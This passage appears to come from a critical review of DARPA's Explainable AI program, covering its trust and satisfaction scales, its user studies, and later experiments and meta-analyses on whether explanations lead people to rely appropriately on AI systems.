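Variance measures how widely answers are spread. If the items are unrelated, high answers on some tend to cancel low answers on others, so the variance of the total is about the sum of the items' variances and alpha is close to 0. If people who score high on one item score high on all of them, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1.

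The team reported an alpha of 0.86 and called the scale's consistency excellent. Consistent items may still measure the wrong thing, since several questions about how attractive a display looks could also have a high alpha. The team also left unclear whose answers produced the figure. They reported it alongside the panel's votes and mentioned no other answers at that point, so it probably measures how consistently the panel judged the statements. If so, it is weak evidence about whether users' satisfaction ratings are consistent.

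Finally, the team tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC rated explanations of familiar technology, such as how cruise control works and how phones give directions. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. The gap was 1.5 times the typical spread of the ratings, a ratio called Cohen's *d*, which counts as a large effect.

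With so few people, even a large gap can arise by chance, so the team calculated an F statistic. It compares the variation in ratings linked to the quality of the explanations with the remaining variation. A larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference. The *p* value is the probability of an F at least as large as the one observed if quality made no difference.

The paper reports F(1,6) = .455 and *p* < .08, which are inconsistent. An F of 0.455 would give a *p* value of about 0.5, or no evidence of a difference. If four people rated each kind of explanation, the printed averages and spreads give an F of 4.55 and a *p* value of about 0.077, so the paper probably misplaced the decimal point in F. The corrected result still does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

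The average of 42.75 is another problem, because eight statements worth up to five points each can total at most 40. The volunteers may have rated all nine original statements, for a maximum of 45.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but eight volunteers are weak evidence for that. The bad explanations were also sparse and contained both irrelevant details and false statements, so people may have marked them down for missing detail without noticing that anything was false. The result therefore does not show how users would rate an explanation that was detailed, fluent and wrong, which is the kind most likely to mislead an analyst.

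*Measures for explainable AI*, the journal version, does not correct these figures. The team left out the validation statistics, described its own evaluations as small-scale, and wrote that further research on the scales' validity would be valuable. The satisfaction scale now has seven statements. It no longer includes the one about whether the explanation helps the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to, which was the closest to DARPA's idea of appropriate trust.

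### Measuring trust

To measure trust, Hoffman and colleagues assembled eight statements, mostly from existing questionnaires about automation. Users rate how far they agree that they are confident in the tool, that its outputs are predictable, and that they can count on it "to be correct all the time". They also rate how far they agree that they feel safe relying on it, that it works quickly, that they are wary of it, that it does better than a novice, and that they like using it for decisions.

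The team recommended this scale without first testing it, arguing that it must be reliable because its items resembled those of older scales proven reliable. That resemblance is a reasonable basis for a first draft, but new combinations of items need their own tests.

The scale also cannot show by itself whether trust is appropriate. An operator who knows that a drone fails under trees should disagree with the statement that it is correct all the time, and would score lower than an operator who trusts it everywhere. To use the scale for DARPA's purpose, researchers would have to compare operators' answers with the drone's performance, and preferably ask about open ground and woods separately.

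A questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has separate statements that the system is deceptive, that it behaves in an underhanded manner, that the user is suspicious of its intent, actions or outputs, and that the user is wary of it. Hoffman and colleagues thought these four "all seem to be asking the same thing" and kept only the one about wariness in the scale they recommended. But a person can be wary of a drone because it is clumsy, without suspecting it of deception. Their scale cannot separate doubts about a system's competence from doubts about its aims, so a system with a hidden objective could score well as long as it performed well.

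The team recommended repeated measurements. Researchers could ask a few of the questions after individual recommendations or explanations, and use the full scale partway through the experiment and at the end. The 2023 version cites findings that people may need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust a system. If so, researchers who gave only one questionnaire at the end of a long session would miss most of the change. The team also recognised that frequent questionnaires burden participants.

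Hoffman and colleagues also suggested observing whether people choose to adopt a system, writing that perhaps the most powerful and direct test is how easy it is to get prospective users to do so. Adoption is at least a behaviour, but it is a poor sign of appropriate reliance. The team noted that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations and willing to adopt a system because of them. The Patriot crews had accepted their system without any explanations.

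### When the measures disagree

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested two common shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). In one online experiment, participants used explanations to predict an AI system's decisions, an artificial or "proxy" task. In another, participants made the decisions themselves with the system's help. The results of the proxy task did not predict those of the real one, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed.

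This is a serious problem for any evaluation that uses only ratings or predictions, and for DARPA's plan to screen explanations with cheap tests before running expensive ones. A team could discard an explanation that would have improved people's decisions, or keep refining one that people liked but that didn't improve their decisions.

Ratings can be informative. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI on Human-Agent Interaction* (2022) found that scores on a questionnaire about transparency, usability and how well people could simulate a system's behaviour correlated with both trust and performance. However, the researchers derived those three dimensions from the experiment's results, so the correlation needs testing on new participants.

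The criticism applies less to DARPA's full framework, because it included performance on the task itself. Hoffman and colleagues also recommended combining several measures, because no single one could capture how a person works with an AI system. If analysts rated an explanation highly and predicted the classifier well, but labeled fewer clips correctly than before, a team that used only the ratings would call the explanation a success. With all three measures, the team would notice the drop in accuracy and could interview the analysts to find out whether the explanation had distracted them or made them too trusting.

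When a study combines several measures and they conflict, performance on a realistic task should count most, because DARPA wanted people to make better decisions with AI systems. Ratings and predictions are more useful for finding out why performance changed. Researchers also need to choose their main measure before they see the results. If an explanation has no effect and a team tests it on ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

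## What the program's user studies found

The program's user studies involved about 12,700 people, most of them working unsupervised. In July 2021, Turek listed six lessons from the studies:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for an explanation to help.
- Explanations help more when the system is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
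- The mental effort of interpreting explanations can make users perform worse.
- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users give a system advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The slide's six lessons do not include a finding that explanations led people to rely on systems appropriately. The slide has no figures to support the lessons, and the one report it cites, from May 2019, covers only the program's first phase.

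Some of these lessons can be checked against published experiments. Five papers by researchers at Oregon State, UT Dallas, Texas A&M and the University of Florida cover at least 650 participants, about 5% of the total. They report several null and negative results as well as gains.

### Describing a game agent and predicting its moves

Oregon State's team wanted people with no training in AI to understand an agent that had learned a simple war game. The agent controls a tank at the centre of a map and must attack something in one of four quadrants. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people at the university, none of whom had taken a course in AI.

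One kind, reward bars, breaks down the number that determines the agent's choice. An agent of this type ordinarily predicts a single total for each possible action, the reward it can expect from then on, and takes the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and had the agent add up the results:

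predicted total for an action = sum of the predictions for the six kinds of reward

In an invented example, the agent predicts 70 points for attacking a fort and 60 for attacking a tank. The totals show only that it prefers the fort. The bars might show that the 70 is 100 for destroying the fort minus 30 for damage to an ally, and that attacking the tank damages no allies. A user could then see that the agent will accept harm to allies for a large enough gain. The bars are also faithful, because the agent chooses by adding up these same numbers.

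The other kind was a set of heat maps, called saliency maps. To produce them, the team changed one property of an object, such as its health or which side it was on, and measured how much the agent's predictions changed.

Participants saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. They predicted each of the agent's 14 moves before seeing the move and any explanation of it. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored higher than people who had seen neither (*p* = .005), with a fairly large gap of about 0.7 of the typical spread in scores. Neither the bars nor the maps alone produced a significant gain over no explanation.

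The predictions were much less consistent. At one move, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they overlooked how much attention the agent gave to its own health, which the maps would have shown. At another, 77% of all participants guessed wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened an ally. No group showed signs of improving with practice.

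Some of these results fit the managers' lessons. At four easy moves, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could help little. At three other moves, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some of those with both had tried to account for everything on the screen, while one successful participant with no explanation had simply assumed the agent would attack the weakest enemy. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

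The reward bars also exposed a fault that was hard to notice from the agent's moves. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random to explore, and so had sometimes hit its allies. Its predictions still included the penalties for those hits, so it predicted heavy losses from friendly fire even when it attacked enemies, although it now attacked allies only when it had no other option. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed this "paranoia", but most people who saw the bars did not mention it.

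### True and false explanations of the same answers

The best evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from a joint experiment by UT Dallas and the University of Florida. For *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. One group worked alone. The other three received an AI system's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that 16 of the 20 answers were right. Of these three groups, one got no explanations, one got the system's true explanations, and one got false explanations that the system had produced for other questions.

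Each explanation marked the video segments the program had relied on and listed the actions, objects and locations it had detected there. People with true explanations made fewer errors than any other group and worked faster than people without explanations. The program's answers alone did not significantly help. People with false explanations made more errors than people without explanations and more than people who worked without the program. The reported test statistic implies that differences between the groups account for about 17% of the variation in participants' error ranks.

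This experiment is unusually informative because it used false explanations, and the psychology team had found no earlier study that gave a comparison group plainly deficient ones. Participants noticed the difference to some extent, rating the true explanations as helpful more often. But they also worked quickly with the false ones, and the researchers suggested that this was because participants had lost confidence in the program and put in less effort.

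The benefit may have had little to do with understanding the program. A correctly marked segment takes the viewer to the moment when someone might be cutting an orange, as a bookmark placed by another person would, while a wrongly marked one takes them somewhere else. In a later test, participants with true explanations predicted the program's answers to 20 new questions no better than those with false explanations or none.

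Nourani and colleagues also recorded how often people gave the same answer as the program. Agreement was close to 80% without explanations, higher with true ones and lower with false ones. The researchers inferred that true explanations had helped people catch the program's mistakes and that false ones had led people to reject right answers. Because the questions had only two possible answers, a person's errors and agreements together determine how often each kind of mistake occurred:

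wrong answers accepted = (errors + agreements − 16) ÷ 2

right answers rejected = (errors − agreements + 16) ÷ 2

With false explanations, errors rose and agreement fell, so on average people must have rejected more right answers, and the inference about underreliance is sound. With true explanations, errors fell and agreement rose, so people must have rejected fewer right answers, which means underreliance fell. But they could have accepted either more or fewer wrong answers, so the direction of the results doesn't show that overreliance fell too. For example, suppose a person without explanations agrees 16 times and makes six errors, three of each kind. If true explanations raise agreement to 17 and reduce errors to five, the person rejects two right answers but still accepts three wrong ones.

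Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), at Texas A&M and Florida, found a smaller gain on a different task and could not attribute it to the explanations. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, they asked 220 people on Mechanical Turk to review news stories, half of them false, and share 12 they believed were true. They analysed results from 201 people. Of the stories shared by people working alone, 68.4% were true, compared with 75.05% for people who had an AI assistant's verdicts and a full set of explanations. The difference amounts to less than one extra true story in 12 and was on the borderline of significance (*p* = .050). The explanations did not significantly improve on the verdicts alone.

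The researchers had arranged the stories so that the assistant was right 75% of the time, with its errors divided equally between true and false stories. Anyone who followed it blindly, sharing only the stories it labelled true, would therefore also have scored about 75%. People with explanations did no better than that.

### More confidence without better predictions

UT Dallas and Florida used a similar cooking-video program for a more open-ended task. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had students check whether a kitchen's staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The students built their own searches, and the program sorted 30 videos into matches and non-matches. About half the students could also see explanations for each video. The researchers varied the order of the rules,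 so some students started with things the program recognised well, such as carrots, and others with things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. The researchers analysed the results of 110 students.

Explanations had no significant effect on errors or time, but the order of the rules did affect errors. People who saw the program's weaknesses first made fewer errors, and order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors that the other factors left unexplained. But these people also underestimated how well the program recognised the things it was good at. The researchers had expected explanations to reduce the influence of first impressions on reliance, but found no evidence that they did.

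Participants then predicted whether the program would match particular video frames to a search. Those with explanations were right 59.9% of the time and those without 60.1%, when guessing would have given 50%. But the group with explanations was significantly more confident in its predictions. This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth that the psychology team had warned about.

These results complicate the managers' lesson about difficulty. Checking rules across 30 videos is harder than answering one question about one video, yet explanations helped only with the single questions. One possible reason is that the videos the program missed were harder to find than its false alarms. A user could find false alarms by checking a short list of matches, but had to look for missed videos in a usually longer list of non-matches. An explanation could help only after the user had opened a missed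 video. DARPA's analyst would have the same problem with activity that a program failed to flag.

The fake-news experiment produced a similar result on prediction. Near the end, participants predicted the assistant's verdict on four stories. People with all the explanations were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 54.65% for people with only a heat map of keywords. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no explanations. One participant wrote that they thought they understood the assistant until they had to predict its verdicts, and that they then got perhaps one in four right.

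Knowing when a system will succeed or fail was central to DARPA's goal, and prediction tests come close to measuring that knowledge. Explanations did not reliably improve participants' predictions in the studies of the tank game, cooking questions, kitchen rules and fake news. The tests may have been too short or too crude to detect an improvement. Participants in the cooking-question experiment saw the program make only four mistakes, and Nourani and colleagues thought people might need longer to learn its weaknesses. *Loss in Value*, a later study of a board-game agent by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, found that scoring predictions as simply right or wrong also discards information.

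Rutgers and GE Healthcare had a more encouraging result when they tested their example-based tool with radiologists. The tool explains a program that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. Its examples include images with and without the condition. According to Turek, radiologists predicted the program's decisions more effectively than they predicted the condition itself.

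This suggests that the radiologists could distinguish what the program would conclude from what was wrong with the patient, which they would need to do to catch its mistakes. But predicting the program's decision and diagnosing the patient are different tasks, and the first could be easier even without examples if the program responds to obvious features of an image. To show that the examples helped, the researchers would need to compare these radiologists with others who saw the program's decisions without examples, and Turek reported no such comparison.

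### The gain from a structured review

After the tank game, Oregon State's team suspected that people found the agent hard to understand partly because it had no coherent model of the game. As Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, the team then built an agent for a game based on *StarCraft II*. The agent predicts how play will develop and searches a tree of possible moves. The explanation is a diagram of part of that tree.

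In one comparison, 11 people saw explanations with this look-ahead and 11 saw a version without it. The first group made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. Ten people in the first group made at least one such comment, compared with five in the second. Groups this small would differ by that much about 6% of the time by chance. The first group also had far more on the screen to comment on, so its larger number of comments does not necessarily mean that it understood the agent better.

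The team also noticed that people had to invent their own method for working through the explanations, so it gave them one. The US Army had developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s as a way for units to learn from an exercise. Oregon State adapted it for judging an AI agent:

1. A facilitator describes the game and what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. Before each decision under review, the user writes down what they think should happen.
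3. The user watches the next part of the game and describes what happened.
4. The user studies the explanation and writes down why the agent acted as it did.
5. The user suggests what the agent should change.
6. At the end, the user draws general lessons from all the decisions.

The team tested the method by giving two groups of experienced gamers the same explanations and asking them to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. Only one group worked through the review questions, and it reported an average of 13.2 problems per person, compared with 6.3 in the other group (*p* < .0001). The group with the questions also found a significantly larger share of the ten flaws the researchers were looking for, and a significantly larger share of the problems it reported were real.

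Both groups had the explanations, so this gain, one of the program's clearest, came from the review. No group did the review without explanations, so the result does not show how much they contributed. The result does support the psychology team's view that people learn by explaining a system to themselves. Dodge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and came to see explainable AI as a form of education.

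The method also suits DARPA's operator, who was to receive explanations in a review after each mission. The Oregon State team wanted users to be able to say when they would let the agent play for them, which is close to appropriate reliance. An operator who can find an agent's flaws has a better basis for that decision. However, the comparison tested only people's ability to find flaws, and people who find a flaw may still misjudge how often it matters.

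### When more trust counted as success

UC Berkeley's team worked on self-driving software that can explain its actions and take advice. A user gives it a rule in words, and the software changes how it drives. A hypothetical rule would be to slow down near a parked ice-cream van because children may run out. Such advice can supply everyday knowledge that the software did not learn from its training data.

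Turek reported that users' advice made the car safer and raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. His slide was headed "User advice significantly improves user trust", and the program's managers later called the result intriguing. The slide gives no sample size or effect size. More importantly, by DARPA's own standard, a rise in trust is a success only if the car deserved it. The improvement in safety justifies some increase, but if advice made the car slightly safer and users much more trusting, they could end up further from appropriate trust than before. People may also trust a system more because they helped to shape it, even if their advice was no good. Researchers could test this by giving some users a car that accepts their advice but does not improve, and seeing whether their trust still rises.

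The program's managers sometimes blurred the same distinction. In the abstract of their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) described the program's goal as enabling end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The abstract leaves out the word "appropriately", which came before "trust" in the original goal, although the word appears later in the article.

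In the fake-news experiment, Mohseni and colleagues interpreted a fall in trust as a success. They had predicted that explanations would make people rate the assistant as more accurate and agree with it more often, but neither happened. People who saw only the keyword heat map agreed with the assistant 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other groups, and gave the lowest estimate of its accuracy, 45.55%. The researchers suggested that the heat map had helped people avoid overtrust by showing them that the assistant relied on keywords.

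This interpretation has some merit. A person who learns that a detector reacts to certain words has good reason to expect it to misjudge satire, or a false story written in sober language. In written comments, 63.5% of the heat-map group mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 17.9% of people who saw no explanations, so they did learn something about the assistant from the heat map.

But the assistant was right 75% of the time in every group. Every group underestimated its accuracy, the heat-map group by the most. If the assistant was also right about 75% of the stories that group shared or reported, then they failed to take correct advice on at least 24% of them (75 − 51). On the evidence they saw, this was underreliance. Some of it may have been neglect, because users had to click to see a verdict, and the researchers counted agreement only if they did. The heat-map group looked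 at verdicts significantly less often than people with all the explanations.

The researchers' two interpretations also make the hypothesis hard to test. If higher trust would have confirmed it and lower trust shows that people avoided overtrust, almost any change in trust can count in favour of explanations. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand how much trust the system deserves and then measuring whether people's trust moves towards that level.

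### How many studies tested appropriate trust

A study of appropriate trust has to compare what people expect from a system with how well it performs. In three of the five papers, this comparison used people's estimates of the system's accuracy. The table shows the effect of explanations in each experiment, compared with the same system without them.

| Experiment | Predicting the system | Doing the task | Agreeing with the system | Estimating its accuracy |
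|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank game | No consistent gain, but better written descriptions with both explanations | No data | No data | No data |
| Cooking questions | No significant change | Fewer errors with true explanations, more with false | More with true explanations, less with false | No significant change |
| Fake news | No significant change | No significant change | Less with the keyword heat map | No significant change |
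| Kitchen rules | No significant change | No significant change | No data | No significant change |

The kitchen experiment by Nourani and colleagues came closest to testing what DARPA meant by knowing when to trust a system. The researchers asked participants to estimate the system's accuracy separately for things it recognised well, such as carrots, and things it recognised badly, such as pineapples, then compared these estimates with its actual accuracy. Explanations made no significant difference to either set of estimates.

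None of these experiments reported separately how often people followed the system when it was right and when it was wrong, so they cannot confirm the managers' lesson that explanations help more when the system is wrong. In the cooking and fake-news experiments, the researchers chose in advance which answers would be wrong and recorded what each participant decided, so they could have reported both figures without running another session.

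## Whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance, in later studies and in military use

DARPA's central premise was that explanations would lead people to rely on AI systems appropriately. The program's published experiments did not settle whether this was true. Researchers outside the program tested it more directly, and some of their results went against it.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

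Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in this evidence. In the eight studies they compared, the system alone was more accurate than the person and system together. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the system alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When a system is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even an uninformative explanation.

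Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The system was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences that a researcher had prepared.

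People did better when they saw the system's answer and confidence score, even without an explanation. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the system alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

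For beer reviews and logic questions, those flat averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The persuasive explanation in the invented example of the 100 images had the same two effects.

Book reviews were an exception, because explanations there made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that participants who kept seeing obvious errors had learned to discount the system.

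The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave the case for a second answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often on those items, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A person can know that a recommendation is doubtful without knowing the right answer. In a sample of participants' written comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the system's reasoning.

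### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people sensibly skip such checks when checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online.

Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted a route to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so a careful user could see the mistake.

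In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers gave other participants the same kind of route in words, as a long list of turns. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who had no explanation. When the highlighted route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

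Money mattered too. In a study of 114 people, overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. A simplified version of the researchers' reasoning shows why:

expected gain from checking = chance that the advice is wrong × value of correcting it

If the advice is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right exit, a check is worth 0.2 cents at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. People will check if that seems worth the effort. If a more reliable system errs only once in 1,000 cases, each check is worth 1/200 as much at the same stakes. Users will then have good reason to stop checking, and they will miss the rare error unless checking takes almost no effort.

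These results support DARPA's aim, but the explanations worked differently from how its psychologists had proposed, which was by improving users' mental model of the AI and leading to appropriate trust. Participants did not need to understand the AI at all. A route that crosses no walls is correct however it was found, and in this experiment no real AI had found it. The explanation proved the answer, and people could check that proof faster than they could solve the maze. An analyst may be able to check a video clip in a similar way for something visible, such as a truck's tailgate being lowered at a certain moment, but usually can't check a judgment about what the driver intends to do this way.

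### Mushrooms, and explanations that teach the wrong lesson

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, a group based in Austria, tested explanations on a task with higher imagined stakes: deciding whether to pick a mushroom. Their largest experiment, with 501 participants, compared different explanations of an image classifier's predictions. Pictures of similar mushrooms improved people's decisions the most. Heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a well-established method, appeared less useful than the researchers had expected. This may be because users can compare two mushrooms by eye, while a heat map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not whether that evidence is good.

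The effects also varied by mushroom. Explanations worked particularly well when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong verdict or to trust a right one. This finding is of limited use to developers, because they cannot know beforehand whether the explanation of a future mistake will expose it or make it look reasonable.

An earlier experiment by the group came closer to what DARPA had hoped for. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, found that people who saw explanations performed better than people who did not, and that their trust was more appropriate. Giving participants general information about how the AI worked had no effect on their performance. This is slight evidence that explanations help more than a briefing, although a briefing that listed the classifier's known mistakes might have helped more than general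 information did.

The group later repeated the task at a public art festival. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* that explanations again helped people decide, but this time did not significantly affect trust.

Explanations can also do harm that doesn't show up in a count of right and wrong decisions. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) reports an experiment with 160 people in which some participants received correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They learned faulty reasoning from the explanation and did worse when they later had to do the task themselves. The usual measures count accepting correct advice as appropriate reliance. An analyst who learned faulty reasoning this way would carry it into cases where the system was unavailable or wrong.

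### Averages over hundreds of results

Single experiments differ so much that researchers have tried to combine their results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on both and study how to divide work between people and machines.

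The relative skill of the two partners mattered much more. If people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. If the AI was better, combining them produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one study illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

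Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones have little basis for choosing between their own opinion and the AI's. If that is right, the users who most need help judging a system's advice may be the least able to use an explanation of it, a problem DARPA did not discuss.

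The null result for explanations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the analysis compared experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and systems. The analysis also pooled good explanations with poor ones, so the benefit of a highlighted route through a maze and the harm of a misleading heat map could cancel out.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger analysis of experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern hardly changed. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though this second figure comes from only 171 of the results.

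This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = .002). Vaccaro and colleagues called this part of the analysis exploratory and warned that it does not establish a cause. They did not report a similar association between explanations and beating the stronger partner. Bansal and colleagues' objection therefore applies again, because explanations could produce these gains simply by persuading people to follow a more accurate machine.

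A third analysis, Atf and Lewis's *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis interpreted this to mean that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it. A correlation alone cannot establish that explainability contributes to trust, since people who already trust a system may also think better of its explanations. The result also does not bear directly on DARPA's goal, because it does not distinguish trust in a good system from trust in a bad one.

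### What the successful explanations have in common

Experiments that distinguish appropriate from inappropriate reliance suggest that an explanation helps most when it lets users quickly check the answer themselves.

| Explanation | What the user could do with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route through a large maze | Look for a crossed wall | Less overreliance |
| The same kind of route as a list of turns | Trace it step by step | About as much overreliance as with no explanation |
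| Pictures of similar mushrooms | Compare them by eye | The largest improvement in decisions |
| Highlighted words in a beer review | Read the evidence for the system's answer | More accurate when the system was right, less when it was wrong |
| Written argument for an answer to a logic question | Judge an argument about as hard as the question | More accurate when the system was right, less when it was wrong |

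Ease of checking does not explain everything. A beer review is short, so a participant could have checked the highlighted words by reading the rest of it. But the highlights drew attention to evidence for the system's answer, and they did not mark mistakes the way a crossed wall does.

Task difficulty creates much of the overreliance that a good explanation can reduce. In the maze experiments, people without explanations accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. This may be why Raees and Papangelis listed task difficulty among the influences that harm appropriate reliance, although Vasconcelos and colleagues found explanations most useful in the hardest mazes. In an easy task, people can find the answer themselves, so an explanation adds little.

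Raees and Papangelis found no effect on appropriate reliance from the common methods that show users similar examples or important features. They found better results for cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by delaying the explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues noted that in one study cognitive forcing had made people reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, and that participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

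Explanations from language models do not fit this pattern well. A model can write a fluent argument for nearly any answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues warned that users may mistake polished style for reliability. Atf and Lewis also cited research showing that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering may not reflect what determined the answer. A model's written argument resembles those in the logic experiment, and checking it can take as long as answering the question. A passage the model supplies from a source document, or a program the user can run, is easier to test.

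### How few explanations researchers test on people

Most explanation methods are never tested in an experiment of this kind. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the US Department of Defense, searched a large database of scientific papers with a librarian. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and 128 of the 253 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of all the papers found. Suh had expected about 30% or 40%, according to the laboratory.

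The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "user" or "human" directly before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and the list did not include "study". It would therefore have missed papers whose abstracts mention only "user studies", a very common term. One of these is the paper reporting Bansal and colleagues' experiment with 1,626 recruits. Suh and colleagues acknowledged that their search was imprecise but argued that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. An earlier review that they cite, covering 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found that one in five had evaluated a method with users. On either figure, most researchers who call a method explainable have not tested its explanations on people.

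The tests that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Some researchers simply asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse one with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many studies used college students to evaluate tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and several relied on two or three experts.

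### The reply from DARPA's side

A defender of the program can use these weaknesses to argue that its aim has not had a fair test. Most of the failures involved keyword highlights and heat maps, which rank near the bottom of the psychology team's Self-Explanation Scorecard. Participants usually had one short session, while the psychologists thought of explanation as continuing through long experience with a system. When Vasconcelos and colleagues designed explanations that exposed mistakes, overreliance fell.

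This reply is partly right, because the failure of a bad heat map to help does not refute the claim that a good explanation would.

Bansal and colleagues had already addressed the point about quality by also testing, for the reviews, explanations that a researcher had selected by hand. More participants found these useful, 53% compared with 38% for the system's own explanations of beer reviews, but participants did not make significantly better decisions with them.

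The defender can answer this too, because the explanations were the kind of persuasive justifications that the psychology team had warned about. The researcher had picked out the most convincing phrase for each answer and, for the logic questions, had written a supporting argument even for wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues drew a similar lesson and called for explanations that are "informative, instead of just convincing".

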